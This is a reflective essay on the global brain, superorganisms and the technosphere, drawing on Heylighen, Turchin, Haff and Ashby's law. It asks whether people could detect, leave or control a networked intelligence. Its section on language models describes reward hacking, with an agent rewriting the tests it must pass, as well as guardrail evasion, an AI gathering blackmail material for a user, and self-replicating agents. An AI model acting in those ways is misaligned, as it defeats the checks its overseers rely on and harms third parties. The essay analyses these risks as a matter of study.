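# Could people detect, leave or control a large networked intelligence, and would it be good for them?

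## What a large networked intelligence would be

A networked intelligence is a network of people, machines or both that solves problems or pursues goals as a whole, beyond what any member does alone. An ant colony is the usual small example. A large one, if it exists, would include most of humanity and its computers. Writers have proposed something of the kind since the nineteenth century, and the internet gave them a concrete candidate.

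A person who checks a route, answers messages and orders groceries in one morning uses several networks that nobody follows from end to end. If those networks were part of a larger mind, could that person tell? Could they leave it or object to what it did, and would they have any reason to?

### The terms

The best-known name for the idea is the *global brain*. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist who studies communication and control in complex systems, used it in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) for the thinking network that all people form with their computers and the links between them. In the narrow sense, the global brain is a set of algorithms that make the web more intelligent, and it can only give advice. In the wide sense, it is the whole community of people who interact through the internet. That community can adopt laws that its members must obey,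 so a reassurance about the narrow sense does not apply to the wide one.

A *superorganism* is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) says biologists agree that ant nests and beehives are superorganisms. He considers human society more like sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone or together. In this picture, the global brain is the superorganism's nervous system.

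*Emergence* occurs when a whole behaves in a way that none of its parts shows or plans. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer gave an example in *The Social Organism* (1860). Lancashire made cotton, Yorkshire made woollens and Staffordshire made pottery, though no ruler had ordered it. This national division of labour arose because each citizen looked after his own welfare.

An *agent* is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. This requires more than emergence, since a traffic jam emerges from drivers' choices but has no goal. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by choosing its own sequence of actions, using tools such as a browser or code. None of these definitions requires consciousness. A network could solve problems as a whole, or even pursue goals, without having any experiences, so the everyday word "mind" implies more than the definition of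 networked intelligence requires.

### Three candidates

People who work together over the internet are the most familiar candidate. They could become more than a crowd through stigmergy, in which one person leaves a trace in a shared medium, the trace prompts someone else to act, and that action leaves another trace. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen gives Wikipedia as the most impressive example. A reader fills a gap in an article, and a stranger corrects the addition. By 2010 the English version had more than three million articles without anyone assigning the work. But Wikipedia stores a great deal of information and relies on its editors to do the thinking, and Heylighen judged it to be far from an active, autonomous global brain.

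A wider candidate counts technology as part of the body. In Heylighen's 2007 model, mines and pumps take in material, refineries convert it, and transport networks distribute it, much as an animal eats, digests and circulates blood. He then asks whether such a system is alive in the sense of *autopoiesis*, a term of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. People and artefacts together produce more people and more artefacts. Countries and firms import components from outside, so Heylighen counts only global society as a whole as autopoietic. Maturana and Varela reserved the term for biological organisms. Heylighen also concedes that he is less concerned with whether society strictly is a superorganism than with whether it is useful to model it as one, which is a much easier claim to defend. The geologist Peter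 Haff calls a worldwide system of people and technology the *technosphere*.

The remaining candidate is a population of interacting AI agents. Heylighen's FAQ describes an early kind of "software agent", a program that learned a user's tastes and fetched web pages to match. The FAQ also includes a broader idea from the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, the *distributed knowledge system*, in which communities of agents, "human and/or computational", interact with networked information. Once the computational agents can write, buy, plan and send each other messages, they might form a larger system that nobody designed, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls an *AI megasystem*.

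The candidates overlap, since AI agents run on the internet and the internet depends on power stations, but they differ in whether and how an individual is part of them. Someone who edits an online encyclopaedia is a working part of the first candidate. A person who has never been online is still part of the technosphere if a lorry brings their food. With a population of AI agents, a person may be only a customer or a bystander rather than a part, and "leaving" can then only mean escaping its effects.

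### How the idea developed

Plato compared the state to the human mind and Hobbes compared it to the human body. Spencer complained that both had treated society as something people build, when it grows. He based his own comparison on four likenesses: societies and organisms both increase in size, become more complex, develop parts that depend on one another, and outlive those parts. He thought the most important difference was that only a special tissue feels in an animal, whereas in a society every member feels and the whole does not. The comparison to a brain had a separate origin. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date, and in a lecture that The Marginalian (2022) quotes, Wells called it "a sort of cerebrum for humanity". He described an institution for storing and sharing knowledge, with no will of its own. The French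 palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had a much more ambitious idea. His *noosphere* was a layer of thought around the Earth in which human minds would eventually unite. *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) presented it as a biological reading of history that left theology intact. He included machines in the noosphere, and Techgnosis, a website on technology and mysticism, quotes him in the early 1950s on "those astounding electronic computers".

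The Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin gave the idea a general theory in 1977, and the British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in a 1982 book. Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web followed in 1991. By the middle of the decade, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had connected Russell's vision with the internet, arguing that a new level of organisation tends to appear once a system has enough fast-communicating parts. He compared two figures, about 10 billion neurons in a brain and nearly 10 billion people on Earth. Heylighen later pointed out that the accepted figure for the brain was nearer 100 billion, so the numbers do not match. Even if they did, a count of parts could not explain how or why they would come to act together. Turchin had tried to explain this in his theory.

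### The metasystem transition

Turchin's central concept is the *metasystem transition*, in which separate units become parts of a new whole that controls them. He and Joslyn define it in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. Begin with a system *S* of any kind and make copies of it, possibly with variations. Unite the copies in a new system *S′* which also contains a mechanism that controls how they behave and how they are produced. *S′* is then a metasystem with respect to *S*. The step also has a functional description. If *A* is the activity at the top level of the old system, the new level has an activity *A′*, and

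control of *A* = *A′*.

The standard example is the origin of bodies. Single cells that could live on their own began to stay together, and at first the "control" was little more than whatever held them in place. Cells then specialised into tissues and organs, and nerves and hormones came to regulate the whole body. The controllers are often modified versions of what they control. Turchin (1991), in *The Metasystem Transition*, notes that nerve cells are basically the same kind of structure as free-living cells, and that officers are likewise "specialized soldiers".

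Heylighen insists that no person or machine controls the global brain, but a metasystem by definition needs a control mechanism. Both can be true if the control lies in the connections between the parts, as it did in the first clumps of cells, which had no separate organ for it. Such control would be hard to locate, and a member of the network might have trouble telling whether it existed.

Turchin's definition is also very broad. It covers an army of conscripts and a computer that translates Fortran programs into machine instructions. So even a clear metasystem transition in human society would leave open whether the result was intelligent. It is also unclear whether society has completed a transition of the relevant kind. Heylighen describes a general consensus among evolutionary biologists that such transitions are rare, because a cooperating group needs elaborate ways to stop free riders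 (members who take the benefits and contribute nothing). He accepts their conclusion that humanity is not yet a superorganism. Turchin had already called humanity a "super-being" with science as its growing brain in *The Phenomenon of Science*, but he allowed that human beings might turn out to be unsuitable material for further integration.

### Four questions

*Detection* means recognising that a network acts as one agent, which is much harder than noticing that it affects you. A weaver who lost his living to a distant mill knew that trade had affected him without having to think of trade as an agent. Spencer remarked that the division of labour advanced in such small steps that few people noticed it until modern times, although everyone's dinner depended on it. The network might also be unaware of people. Heylighen quotes a passage in which Edgar Allan Poe imagines the Earth as one sentient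 being that notices people as little as people notice the microbes inside them.

*Opting out* means leaving as an individual, and it has three levels. The first is to stop using a network, which a person can do by closing their account. The second is to avoid being recorded by it, which depends partly on what other people upload. The third is to avoid being affected by it, which may be impossible for anyone who buys food or uses money.

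*Control* is the ability to set what the network does, correct it or stop it. It does not require full understanding, since people switch off machines they could not repair.

A network is *benevolent* if it is good for the people in it. Its aims and effects should be judged separately, because a network with no aims might have excellent effects, as Spencer thought the division of labour did, and one with kind aims might do harm by mistake. Spencer also argued that because a community has no consciousness of its own, it exists for the benefit of its citizens, and nobody may sacrifice them to it. But if a networked intelligence could be happy or miserable, its welfare might have to be weighed against that of its members, and Spencer's reason for putting the members first would no longer apply.

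Whether people could detect, leave or control a large networked intelligence, and whether it would be good for them, are largely separate questions. A network that ran every farm and hospital well would be good for people even though nobody could leave it, while a messaging service that made its users wretched would be harmful even if it deleted their accounts on request. People can also leave a network they have never detected, for example by moving to a remote valley for the quiet. A regulator could even control one unknowingly, by breaking up a group of companies to lower prices and so halting a larger agent that no one had suspected. Turchin worried about a combination that is harder to object to, the "absolutely stable and, subjectively, absolutely happy society" of Zamyatin's and Huxley's novels, whose members would be content but would have lost the ability to change course. He proposed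 guaranteeing that no level of control is ever final, though he was unsure that anyone could do so.

The answer to each question also depends on whether one person acts alone or many act together. Heylighen argues that the global brain would cease to exist if people decided to stop using it. That may be true if everyone stopped at once, but a single user's departure would change nothing. People could also be caught in a *collective trap*, in which each person stays although all would prefer that everyone left. Heylighen expects those who join to gain such a competitive advantage that the rest will have to follow, so such a trap could form even if nobody forced anyone to join.

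The difference can also favour the individual. A hermit can leave an economy that other people keep running, but Spencer reckoned that if the whole system of exchange stopped suddenly, multitudes would die within about a week. Turchin argued that one person can sometimes affect history, even among three billion people (his figure for the world's population). The common view that one person can't relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only to parts that act independently. In a tightly connected system small differences can grow, so one act may occasionally decide a great deal. This gives the person influence but falls well short of control, because they usually can't foresee the result.

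Heylighen and other global-brain theorists hold that a large networked intelligence would serve its members, because its goals would be formed from theirs. Haff and Schneider, for different reasons, hold that a system this large could follow a course that the people inside it cannot steer. Sceptics hold that no such intelligence exists, because a network can influence billions of people without meeting the criteria for a group agent.

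## The view that the network would serve its members

Heylighen expects a large networked intelligence to serve its members because it could draw only on what they know, do and want. He first argued this in 2000, when the web consisted mostly of linked pages, in the *Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web. The FAQ has eight questions under the heading "Should we be afraid of the GB?" He has defended the same conclusion ever since, though his arguments have changed with the technology.

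### Markets, advice and traffic rules

Heylighen answers that the network would have no values apart from humanity's. He compares it to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy demand, meaning what the public collectively wants. If people wanted less pollution, the network would steer them towards cleaner products. It could also cater to minority tastes, finding early jazz for one listener and baroque music for another.

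He acknowledges that markets produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution, and that societies use regulations, taxes and subsidies to limit the damage. The global brain would need similar correction from time to time, through new standards or safeguards in its algorithms. He suggests that a supranational body representing all users could make these changes, on the model of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. But demand affects a market only when someone can pay, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's need. A network that learns from use has a similar bias towards whoever uses it most, so even if its goals are those of its users, it may not give each user equal weight.

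An intelligent web could only advise people, not force them, and Heylighen expects them to be glad of the advice in most cases because it draws on far more experience than any one person has. He accepts that nobody could check the advice completely. The system could pick out the most important reasons for a recommendation, but the full list would be too long for a human brain. This doesn't worry him, because nobody fully understands society either and most people live in it fairly contentedly. The comparison is not very reassuring, because someone who can't check a piece of advice and has found its source reliable will mostly follow it, even though they are free to refuse.

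The wider community could impose laws, but Heylighen replies that people would probably have faced similar and more rigid ones without it. He also argues that good rules increase freedom, as the traffic code does. A driver who gives up the right to use the other side of the road can travel safely almost anywhere. Because the same rules would apply to everyone, he expects governments and corporations to lose power over individual users. The traffic analogy suits conventions, where people mainly need to agree on a rule and care little which one it is. It is less helpful for rules that burden some people much more than others, such as a limit on carbon dioxide, one of his own examples.

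He sees no reason in principle why the network should not tolerate people who stay outside it, as societies have tolerated hermits and tramps. His one condition is that outsiders must not harm those inside, and he mentions criminals and people with mental disturbances as possible exceptions. He doesn't say who would decide what counts as harm.

Heylighen also rejects the comparison with the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who share a single mind. If everybody made the same choices, he argues, the network would be no smarter than one person. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. He adds that if every ant in a colony followed the existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of them ran out. This is a good argument that a network of identical minds would be stupid,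 but it doesn't show that a real network would stay diverse. A network could lose its diversity and suffer for it without getting it back.

Heylighen writes that the global brain is "not an autonomous system that could suddenly decide no longer to obey commands". But elsewhere in the FAQ he sees no obstacle in principle to algorithms that monitor and improve themselves, and he says that people would then have to make sure the system didn't develop in ways they didn't want. His assurance therefore applies only to a network that can't monitor and improve itself.

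He also argues that machines would not replace people because evolution tends to keep components that work and build on them, and the human brain is a very well-tested component. He concludes that a brain combined with something else will always be greater than that other thing alone. But this holds only while the brain contributes something. For example, a person who had to approve every move of a strong chess program would mostly slow it down.

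### How a web could learn from its readers

Shopkeepers learn what people want from what sells. Most web pages are free, so a network needs some other sign of what readers want. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a method called *web learning*, based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active in close succession. If the same user reads two pages within a short interval, the system similarly adds weight to the link between them, or creates a link if there was none. Each page displays only the links above a minimum weight, so links that readers neglect eventually disappear.

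A further rule, which *Principia Cybernetica* used, creates shortcuts. In *Dynamic Linking of Smart Digital Objects Based on User Navigation Patterns*, when a reader goes from one item to a second and then to a third, the system also strengthens the direct link from the first to the third.

Suppose a gardening site has a general page on tomatoes, a page on plant diseases and a page on tomato blight. The tomato page links to the disease page and the disease page links to the blight page, each with a weight of 10. There is no direct link from tomatoes to blight. Let the rules be as follows (the numbers are invented for the example):

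- A reader who follows a link adds 1 to its weight.
- A reader who gets from tomatoes to blight by way of the disease page also adds 0.5 to the direct link.
- Every link loses half its weight at the end of each week.
- Readers can see a link only if its weight is at least 3.

Ten readers visit the tomato page each week, all looking for blight. In the first week they all take the long route. The two old links rise to 20 and fall back to 10. The direct link gains 10 × 0.5 = 5, which halves to 2.5, so it stays hidden. In the second week the direct link gains another 5 and ends at (2.5 + 5) / 2 = 3.75, which makes it visible. From the third week all ten readers use it, and the old links start to fade.

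| | Tomatoes → diseases | Diseases → blight | Tomatoes → blight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | no link |
| End of week 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 (hidden) |
| End of week 2 | 10 | 10 | 3.75 (visible) |
| End of week 3 | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| End of week 4 | 2.5 (hidden) | 2.5 (hidden) | 8.4 |

The network learned that these gardeners cared about blight from ten people a week clicking on what they wanted, without an editor deciding it or any reader setting out to reorganise the site. But somebody did choose the rules, and those affected which links could appear. If the minimum weight had been 6, the direct link would never have appeared, because its weight would have levelled off at 5 while readers kept taking the long route.

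The method also worked in a small public experiment, which Principia Cybernetica Web ran twice in 1995 for a few weeks each time, using 150 nouns in place of pages. The links began with small random weights, and visitors moved from word to word. *Cluster Analysis of Word Associations* reports that the words formed several groups of related ones, although the researchers had tried to choose unrelated words. The conditions were favourable, because people largely agree about which words belong together and nobody makes money from a link between two nouns, whereas many people on the open web have a reason to promote their own pages.

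Web learning might also become a tyranny of the majority, since it rewards whatever most readers choose. Heylighen replies that it only adds links and leaves the page author's links in place, and that different communities read different sites, so even the smallest group can shape the links around its own interests. The first reply holds only if authors' links are exempt from the rule that removes neglected links. Otherwise, in the gardening example, readers could no longer go from the tomato page to the general page on diseases after the fourth week. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* counts it as a gain in efficiency when one direct link replaces the documents in between, which is true for readers who didn't need those documents.

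A click shows what someone did, but they may regret it a minute later. Heylighen's *The Global Brain* describes a later model that avoids this problem. It is a simulation in which people and devices pass problems, opportunities and questions to one another, and a link gains weight whenever someone benefits from what came along it. Reinforcing benefit is much better than reinforcing use. But benefit, which the programmer can define in a simulation, has to be measured on the real web, where clicks are far easier to count.

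### Private profiles and mere advice

Two of Heylighen's reassurances can now be compared with the networks people use. One is about privacy. Heylighen argued that web learning needs only collective frequencies, such as how many readers went from one page to another, and not the readers' names. The system could still make personal recommendations from a profile of the user's preferences, kept "strictly on the user's own computer". He admitted that there was not yet a standard for making the data anonymous, and that many firms already collected information about their users. Heylighen (2002) repeated the claim in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* without that admission.

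The large networks that most people use did not develop in this way. Shops, video sites and social networks generally keep a person's history on their own servers, attached to an account, so someone who logs in on a borrowed laptop sees their usual recommendations. Most chatbots likewise show a user's old conversations on a new phone. The private design is still possible, and some phone software learns its owner's habits without sending that information anywhere.

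Web learning across many sites would require their owners to agree on a common protocol, which Heylighen expected to be difficult for technical, economic and political reasons. A central database of everyone's browsing, like those that search engines kept, would avoid this problem. He thought it fitted poorly with a self-organising network and would probably be only a short-term solution, but the approach has lasted a quarter of a century. This affects more than privacy, because a company that holds the profiles can also decide how to use them. It may recommend what earns the most money, which doesn't always suit the user. The claim that the network's goals are those of its users was most plausible for a web in which no such company stood between the network and its users.

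The other claim is that the network only advises. Even in 2000, Heylighen imagined people using the global brain to order a pizza, call a taxi or switch on the heating just by thinking. The 2002 essay starts from a real Brussels website that worked out the quickest route by public transport, and adds features one at a time. A personal software agent stores the traveller's preferences and negotiates the fare. The traveller pays automatically at the end of each leg of the journey. The system sends vans to wherever people are waiting and redirects traffic around accidents. It also adjusts prices for the good of society, raising the price of polluting options as the air gets worse, so that the train may be cheaper than the bus even if it costs more to run.

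This could be an excellent transport system, but it does much more than advise. The traveller can still refuse the train, but at a price the system has set. A passenger whose van changes route to collect someone else may have no choice to make. AI agents now routinely go beyond advice in the same way. Their users can set limits or ask to approve each action, but an agent that needs approval for everything saves little work. A third person affected by an agent's action never received any advice to refuse.

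### "Return to Eden?"

Heylighen's hopes grew as the internet did. Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden*, argues that the next great leap in intelligence will not happen inside a single AI system. It will be spread across all people and their artefacts, connected through the internet. He expects this intelligence to have practical versions of four attributes that believers ascribe to God, probably within a few decades:

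- *Omniscience* is knowing everything needed to solve people's problems.
- *Omnipresence* is being available anywhere and at any time.
- *Omnipotence* is being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost.
- *Omnibenevolence* is aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

The result would be a return to the Garden of Eden, with abundance and peace, and the global brain would help people develop their abilities as far as possible.

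Heylighen reaches this forecast by extrapolating from trends in technology and from evolutionary mechanisms. The trends can give some support to the first three attributes, which are abilities. The fourth, benevolence, has to rest on his account of how networks organise themselves, because faster networks and cheaper sensors are no evidence for it. People and devices keep the connections that prove useful and drop the others, which he thinks leads to more cooperation and less conflict. But a connection can benefit the two parties it joins and harm a third, as when two firms agree to keep prices high. According to the FAQ, the network would serve each user's own goals, whether that user preferred jazz or baroque music. The greatest happiness for the greatest number is a different aim, because it can require a minority to lose so that a majority gains.

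Heylighen calls his scenario fundamentally optimistic and presents it as a counterweight to predictions of doom, but he lists four serious dangers. Failures could cascade through a tightly connected system, as when a power cut stops phones and payment machines. *Psychological parasites* could spread and make people lose touch with reality. People could lose some of their abilities through an unnatural, passive way of life. Overly rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. He holds that nobody can predict the exact effects of such disturbances, because a small cause can have a large effect in such a system.

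Heylighen proposes a "global immune system" as one precaution, an idea that grew out of his 2007 prediction of a computer immune system. The analogy is easy to follow for software, because a program can recognise and isolate a virus much as a body does. It is much harder to apply to the parasites that affect belief, because someone would have to decide which ideas were infections, and people disagree about that more than they do about computer viruses. Real immune systems also sometimes attack the body they protect. If this one treated a backlash against the network as a disease, it would suppress the disagreement that Heylighen thinks the network needs to be intelligent.

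### Hibbard's machines

The FAQ describes a network whose values come from millions of people, none of whom has much influence alone. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard considered a global brain whose largest nodes are machines far more capable than any person. A few machines would then do most of the thinking, and ordinary users' habits might no longer determine the network's direction. Hibbard concluded that people must design the machines' values for everyone's good. In his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), he proposed designing them to maximise human happiness.

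In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) recounts a well-known objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine that maximises happiness needs some way to measure it. If it counts smiling faces, its most efficient plan is to fill the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others answered that nobody could call such a machine intelligent. But the machine might distinguish smileys from happy people perfectly well and still make smileys if its design rewarded that. Heylighen himself says that poorly specified values are a real problem in AI.

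His own argument is a stronger objection to Hibbard's plan than the smileys are. He gives the example of a shopper choosing a product, who considers price, safety, elegance, sustainability, the effort of getting it and other criteria. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, nobody could score each one exactly, or say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Most human values are also implicit, so people couldn't write them all down. If this is right, no designer can give a machine a formula for everyone's good. The argument also counts against Heylighen's earlier definition of omnibenevolence as the greatest happiness for the greatest number, because that is itself a single measure to maximise.

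### Language models without a drive

Heylighen suggests instead that machines can pick up human values without anyone writing them down. His August 2026 paper is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. He wrote it to answer the fear that such systems have hidden goals and might come to dominate or get rid of people.

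Heylighen begins with the fact that an organism has to keep producing its own components or it dies. Natural selection has given organisms ways to avoid dying, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. For Heylighen, this is where the difference between good and bad comes from. He traces the desire for power to the same source, since organisms that had to compete for food and mates evolved a drive to get ahead of their rivals.

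A language model has no such history. If the electricity fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff have to restore the supply. It does nothing between inputs. Heylighen calls it *allotelic*, meaning that its goals come from others. A user supplies the main goal, and the model can only form smaller goals that serve it. People keep the models that they find useful, so selection favours models that please their users. He also sees a danger in this, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce people's delusions, and he cites reports of psychosis and suicide.

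A language model gets its values from the text it is trained on. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is very likely to continue with "morally wrong" and practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport". Most authors write things that their readers find acceptable, so a model that imitates them learns their norms as well as their facts. Heylighen uses this against the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen answers that a language model would never list human flesh as a raw material for a paperclip factory, because nothing in its training text makes that a plausible continuation.

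Heylighen is probably right about the factory, but he oversimplifies what the text contains. Human writing includes thrillers, war propaganda and the memoirs of swindlers, and a model that imitates writing well can continue those too. He accepts that models need *guardrails* (training that makes them refuse harmful requests) and that users sometimes get around these. Text therefore gives a model a thorough knowledge of human values and some inclination to follow them, but it can't guarantee that the model will.

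Models are trained by *reinforcement learning* as well as by reading. The system tries different actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Sometimes it gets the highest score by doing something the designers never intended, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, an agent rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests, even though no user asked it to. The agent can learn this without a survival instinct or ill will. Training can therefore add a goal that nobody chose, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that a model's goals come only from its users.

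Heylighen offers a partial answer to reward hacking. He expects reinforcement to produce systems that serve people, because it is a kind of selection and people decide what to reward. But he explains that this can fail because a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target (*Goodhart's law*), as when teachers prepare pupils for the test at the expense of understanding. Similarly, rewarding a system for useful work may partly teach it to produce work that only looks useful.

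The other part of his answer is that a system devoted to maximising one score could never become very dangerous, because it would be overwhelmed by possibilities. He calls this the *frame problem*. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could evaluate them all, and a goal such as removing every possible obstacle would be worse still. Real intelligence, on this view, needs many competing values to show it what is relevant, and these would hold any single obsession in check.

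The arithmetic rules out a perfect maximiser, but an imperfect one could still be dangerous. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and he does argue that extra computing power helps much less with open problems such as markets or politics. The remaining dispute is whether an agent could use a broad, humanlike sense of what is relevant to pursue a narrow end. Some people do, such as the successful embezzler, who has to know very well what his colleagues value and what they will notice.

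An AI system with no selfish drive can still harm people, as one of Heylighen's own examples shows. A user who is about to lose his job asks an AI system for help. On his behalf, the system looks for incriminating information about his boss, which it could use for blackmail. Heylighen thinks guardrails can prevent such obvious wrongs, and he regards unintended harm of this sort as the real problem of aligning AI with human values. His position is more modest than the claim that the network would serve its members. The network would serve whoever gave the instructions, possibly at the expense of other members such as the boss.

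Heylighen also argues that AI agents could acquire goals of their own, in his strict sense, if they could copy themselves and the copies varied. Selection would then favour the agents that spread best, whether or not people found them useful, and these agents might compete with people for electricity, as organisms compete for food. He compares them to computer viruses with the intelligence to adapt, and advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. His case for a benevolent network therefore assumes that people will keep deciding which systems get copied.

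## The view that the network would escape its members' control

Peter Haff and Susan Schneider doubt Heylighen's assumption that people can decide which systems survive. Both think the network could escape its members' control without being hostile. In Haff's account, people keep a worldwide technological system running because their lives depend on it, but it is too complex for any of them to steer. In Schneider's, rival companies build AI services that begin to work as one system, which none of the companies owns or fully understands.

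### Haff's six rules

Haff, a physicist by training and an emeritus professor of geology and civil engineering at Duke University, treats technology as a new layer of the Earth, alongside air, water, rock and living matter. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) counts most people as parts of this layer, together with domestic animals, farm soils, transistors, artworks, legal treatises, armies and nation states. Nobody planned the layer as a whole. It grew wherever there was an opportunity, through feedback that Haff compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. For instance, a new road brings traffic, the traffic brings shops, and the shops create demand for a wider road.

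Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summarises the technosphere's behaviour in six rules. (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet.) The philosopher Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, explains each rule and gives examples for several.

- *Inaccessibility*: the large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of the people in it. The world oil market can make a motorist drive less only through something on a human scale, such as the price on a petrol pump.
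- *Impotence*: most people cannot significantly influence a large technological system. Governments rarely change a policy because someone complains. There are exceptions, such as saboteurs who damage a power grid and black out part of a country.
- *Control*: a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than they have. A crew can steer a navy ship because its designers matched the controls to what a crew can do. Nobody did this for the technosphere.
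- *Reciprocity*: a person can interact directly only with systems of roughly their own size. These include a car or a mobile phone, but not a microchip or the whole technosphere.
- *Performance*: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* mentions paying the electricity bill, fixing a home router and clearing out a storm drain.
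- *Provision*: the technosphere must provide most people with surroundings in which they can survive and do that work.

The rule of inaccessibility means that the largest systems cannot reach anyone directly, but they can still influence people in steps. For example, a central bank raises its interest rate, a lender changes its terms, and a couple decide not to buy a house. The couple deal only with the lender and may never think about the central bank. Haff's blog *Being Human in the Anthropocene* (2018) uses the name "Anthropocene Illusion" for the belief that human agency drives the modern world. Haff accepts that the illusion is useful, because it helps people connect what they want with what they can do about it.

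The rules of performance and provision make people and the technosphere depend on each other. According to Mendes, Haff estimates that without the technosphere the world's population would fall to about 10 million, close to its Stone Age level, so people could not dismantle it without a catastrophe. Haff accepts that a few people become hermits. Heylighen had used hermits and tramps as examples of people a society can tolerate. Haff writes that, to the technosphere, those who cannot work, such as the sick and the homeless, are "broken parts" to be discarded unless someone can repair them. In his account the technosphere provides for people because it needs their work, which leaves open whether it would still do so if machines could do that work.

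### A purpose without a mind

Haff later added a *rule of agency*, under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He does not take this to imply that the system is conscious or intends anything. When the power fails, for example, automatic switches and repair crews start work at once to restore the supply, so the grid seems, as Technosphere Magazine puts it, to repair itself "as if it were autonomous". The engineers work at night for ordinary reasons, such as their pay and wanting the lights on at home, and none of them has to care about the survival of the technosphere.

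Haff (2018), in *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, extends his general rules to all systems, from mobile phones to universities and military alliances. If even a phone has the purpose of surviving, then having that purpose implies very little. A phone does almost nothing to stay in working order, and its owner has to charge it. A simpler explanation of why large systems seem to be trying to survive is that people repair the systems they rely on, and the systems that nobody repaired are gone. The technosphere may therefore tend to persist without pursuing a goal, in which case it would not be an agent. That would not make it any easier to control, since things without goals, such as flooding rivers, can also be hard to control.

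### Ten responses to a thousand disturbances

The rule of control matters most of the six rules here because, under it, control would be impossible, not just rare. Haff supports it with the law of requisite variety, Ashby's rule that a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. A controller with fewer responses can still narrow the range of outcomes, but only to a limited extent.

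Imagine a control room with a circular dial numbered from 0 to 999. There are 1,000 possible faults, and each sends the needle to a different number. The operator has ten buttons, which turn the needle back by 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. If a fault sends the needle to 738, he presses the button for 700 and the needle ends at 38. By choosing the right button each time, he can always bring the needle to a number between 0 and 99, which reduces the possible outcomes from 1,000 to 100.

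No strategy can do better. The operator has to deal with 1,000 faults using ten buttons, so he must use at least one button for 100 or more of them. That button leaves the needle at a different number for each of those faults, which already makes 100 outcomes. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses = 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100.

To bring the needle to the same number every time, the operator would need 1,000 buttons.

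This result assumes that the same response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. The assumption holds for the dial because each button turns the needle by a fixed amount, so if two faults move the needle to different numbers, pressing the same button after each still leaves it at different numbers. The assumption would fail if one button returned the needle to zero from anywhere, and the operator would then need only that button.

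To apply the law to the technosphere, Haff treats people as the operator and the system's behaviours as the faults. He has only indirect evidence that the behaviours outnumber people's responses. The technosphere has run worldwide for years although nobody understands how, which he takes to suggest that it can behave in more ways than people know of or can regulate. Nobody has counted the behaviours, and the count would depend on how finely one described them. Described molecule by molecule, a car engine can behave in vastly more ways than a driver can press the pedals, but she can still easily control the car's speed.

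Control also comes in degrees. The operator with ten buttons eliminated nine-tenths of the possible outcomes, which was enough control if every number below 100 was safe.

A controller can often work by responding only to coarse features of a system. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, but it can keep a room comfortable despite open windows, sunshine or a crowd of guests because it reacts only to the temperature. Similarly, a town can limit the speed of traffic without predicting individual journeys. In such cases, many situations call for the same response, or one response produces an acceptable result in all of them, so the controller doesn't have to match each behaviour separately. Haff's rule of control therefore doesn't hold for every person and every technological system.

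A weaker version of the rule still holds. Multi-scale versions of Ashby's law distinguish between small and large events. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) develops a version in which a system needs, at each scale, at least as much complexity as the relevant events around it. A controller that works with coarse features can ignore small events but still has to match the large ones. A thermostat, for example, can do nothing about a burst pipe. The paper also describes a trade-off between variety at smaller and larger scales. Billions of people acting individually can do an enormous variety of things. To act on the scale of a pandemic or a financial crisis, many of them have to do the same thing, and each gives up some freedom to do something else. Control then depends on whether institutions can produce enough different large-scale responses for the large-scale events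 they face.

Switching the technosphere off would be the most powerful coarse response, but it is not realistic if Haff's estimate that 10 million people would survive is roughly right. Every regulator is also part of the technosphere, so the whole always has at least as many behaviours as the regulator. But a part can still control something important about the whole, as a thermostat controls the temperature of the house it is in.

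### Bans and phase-outs

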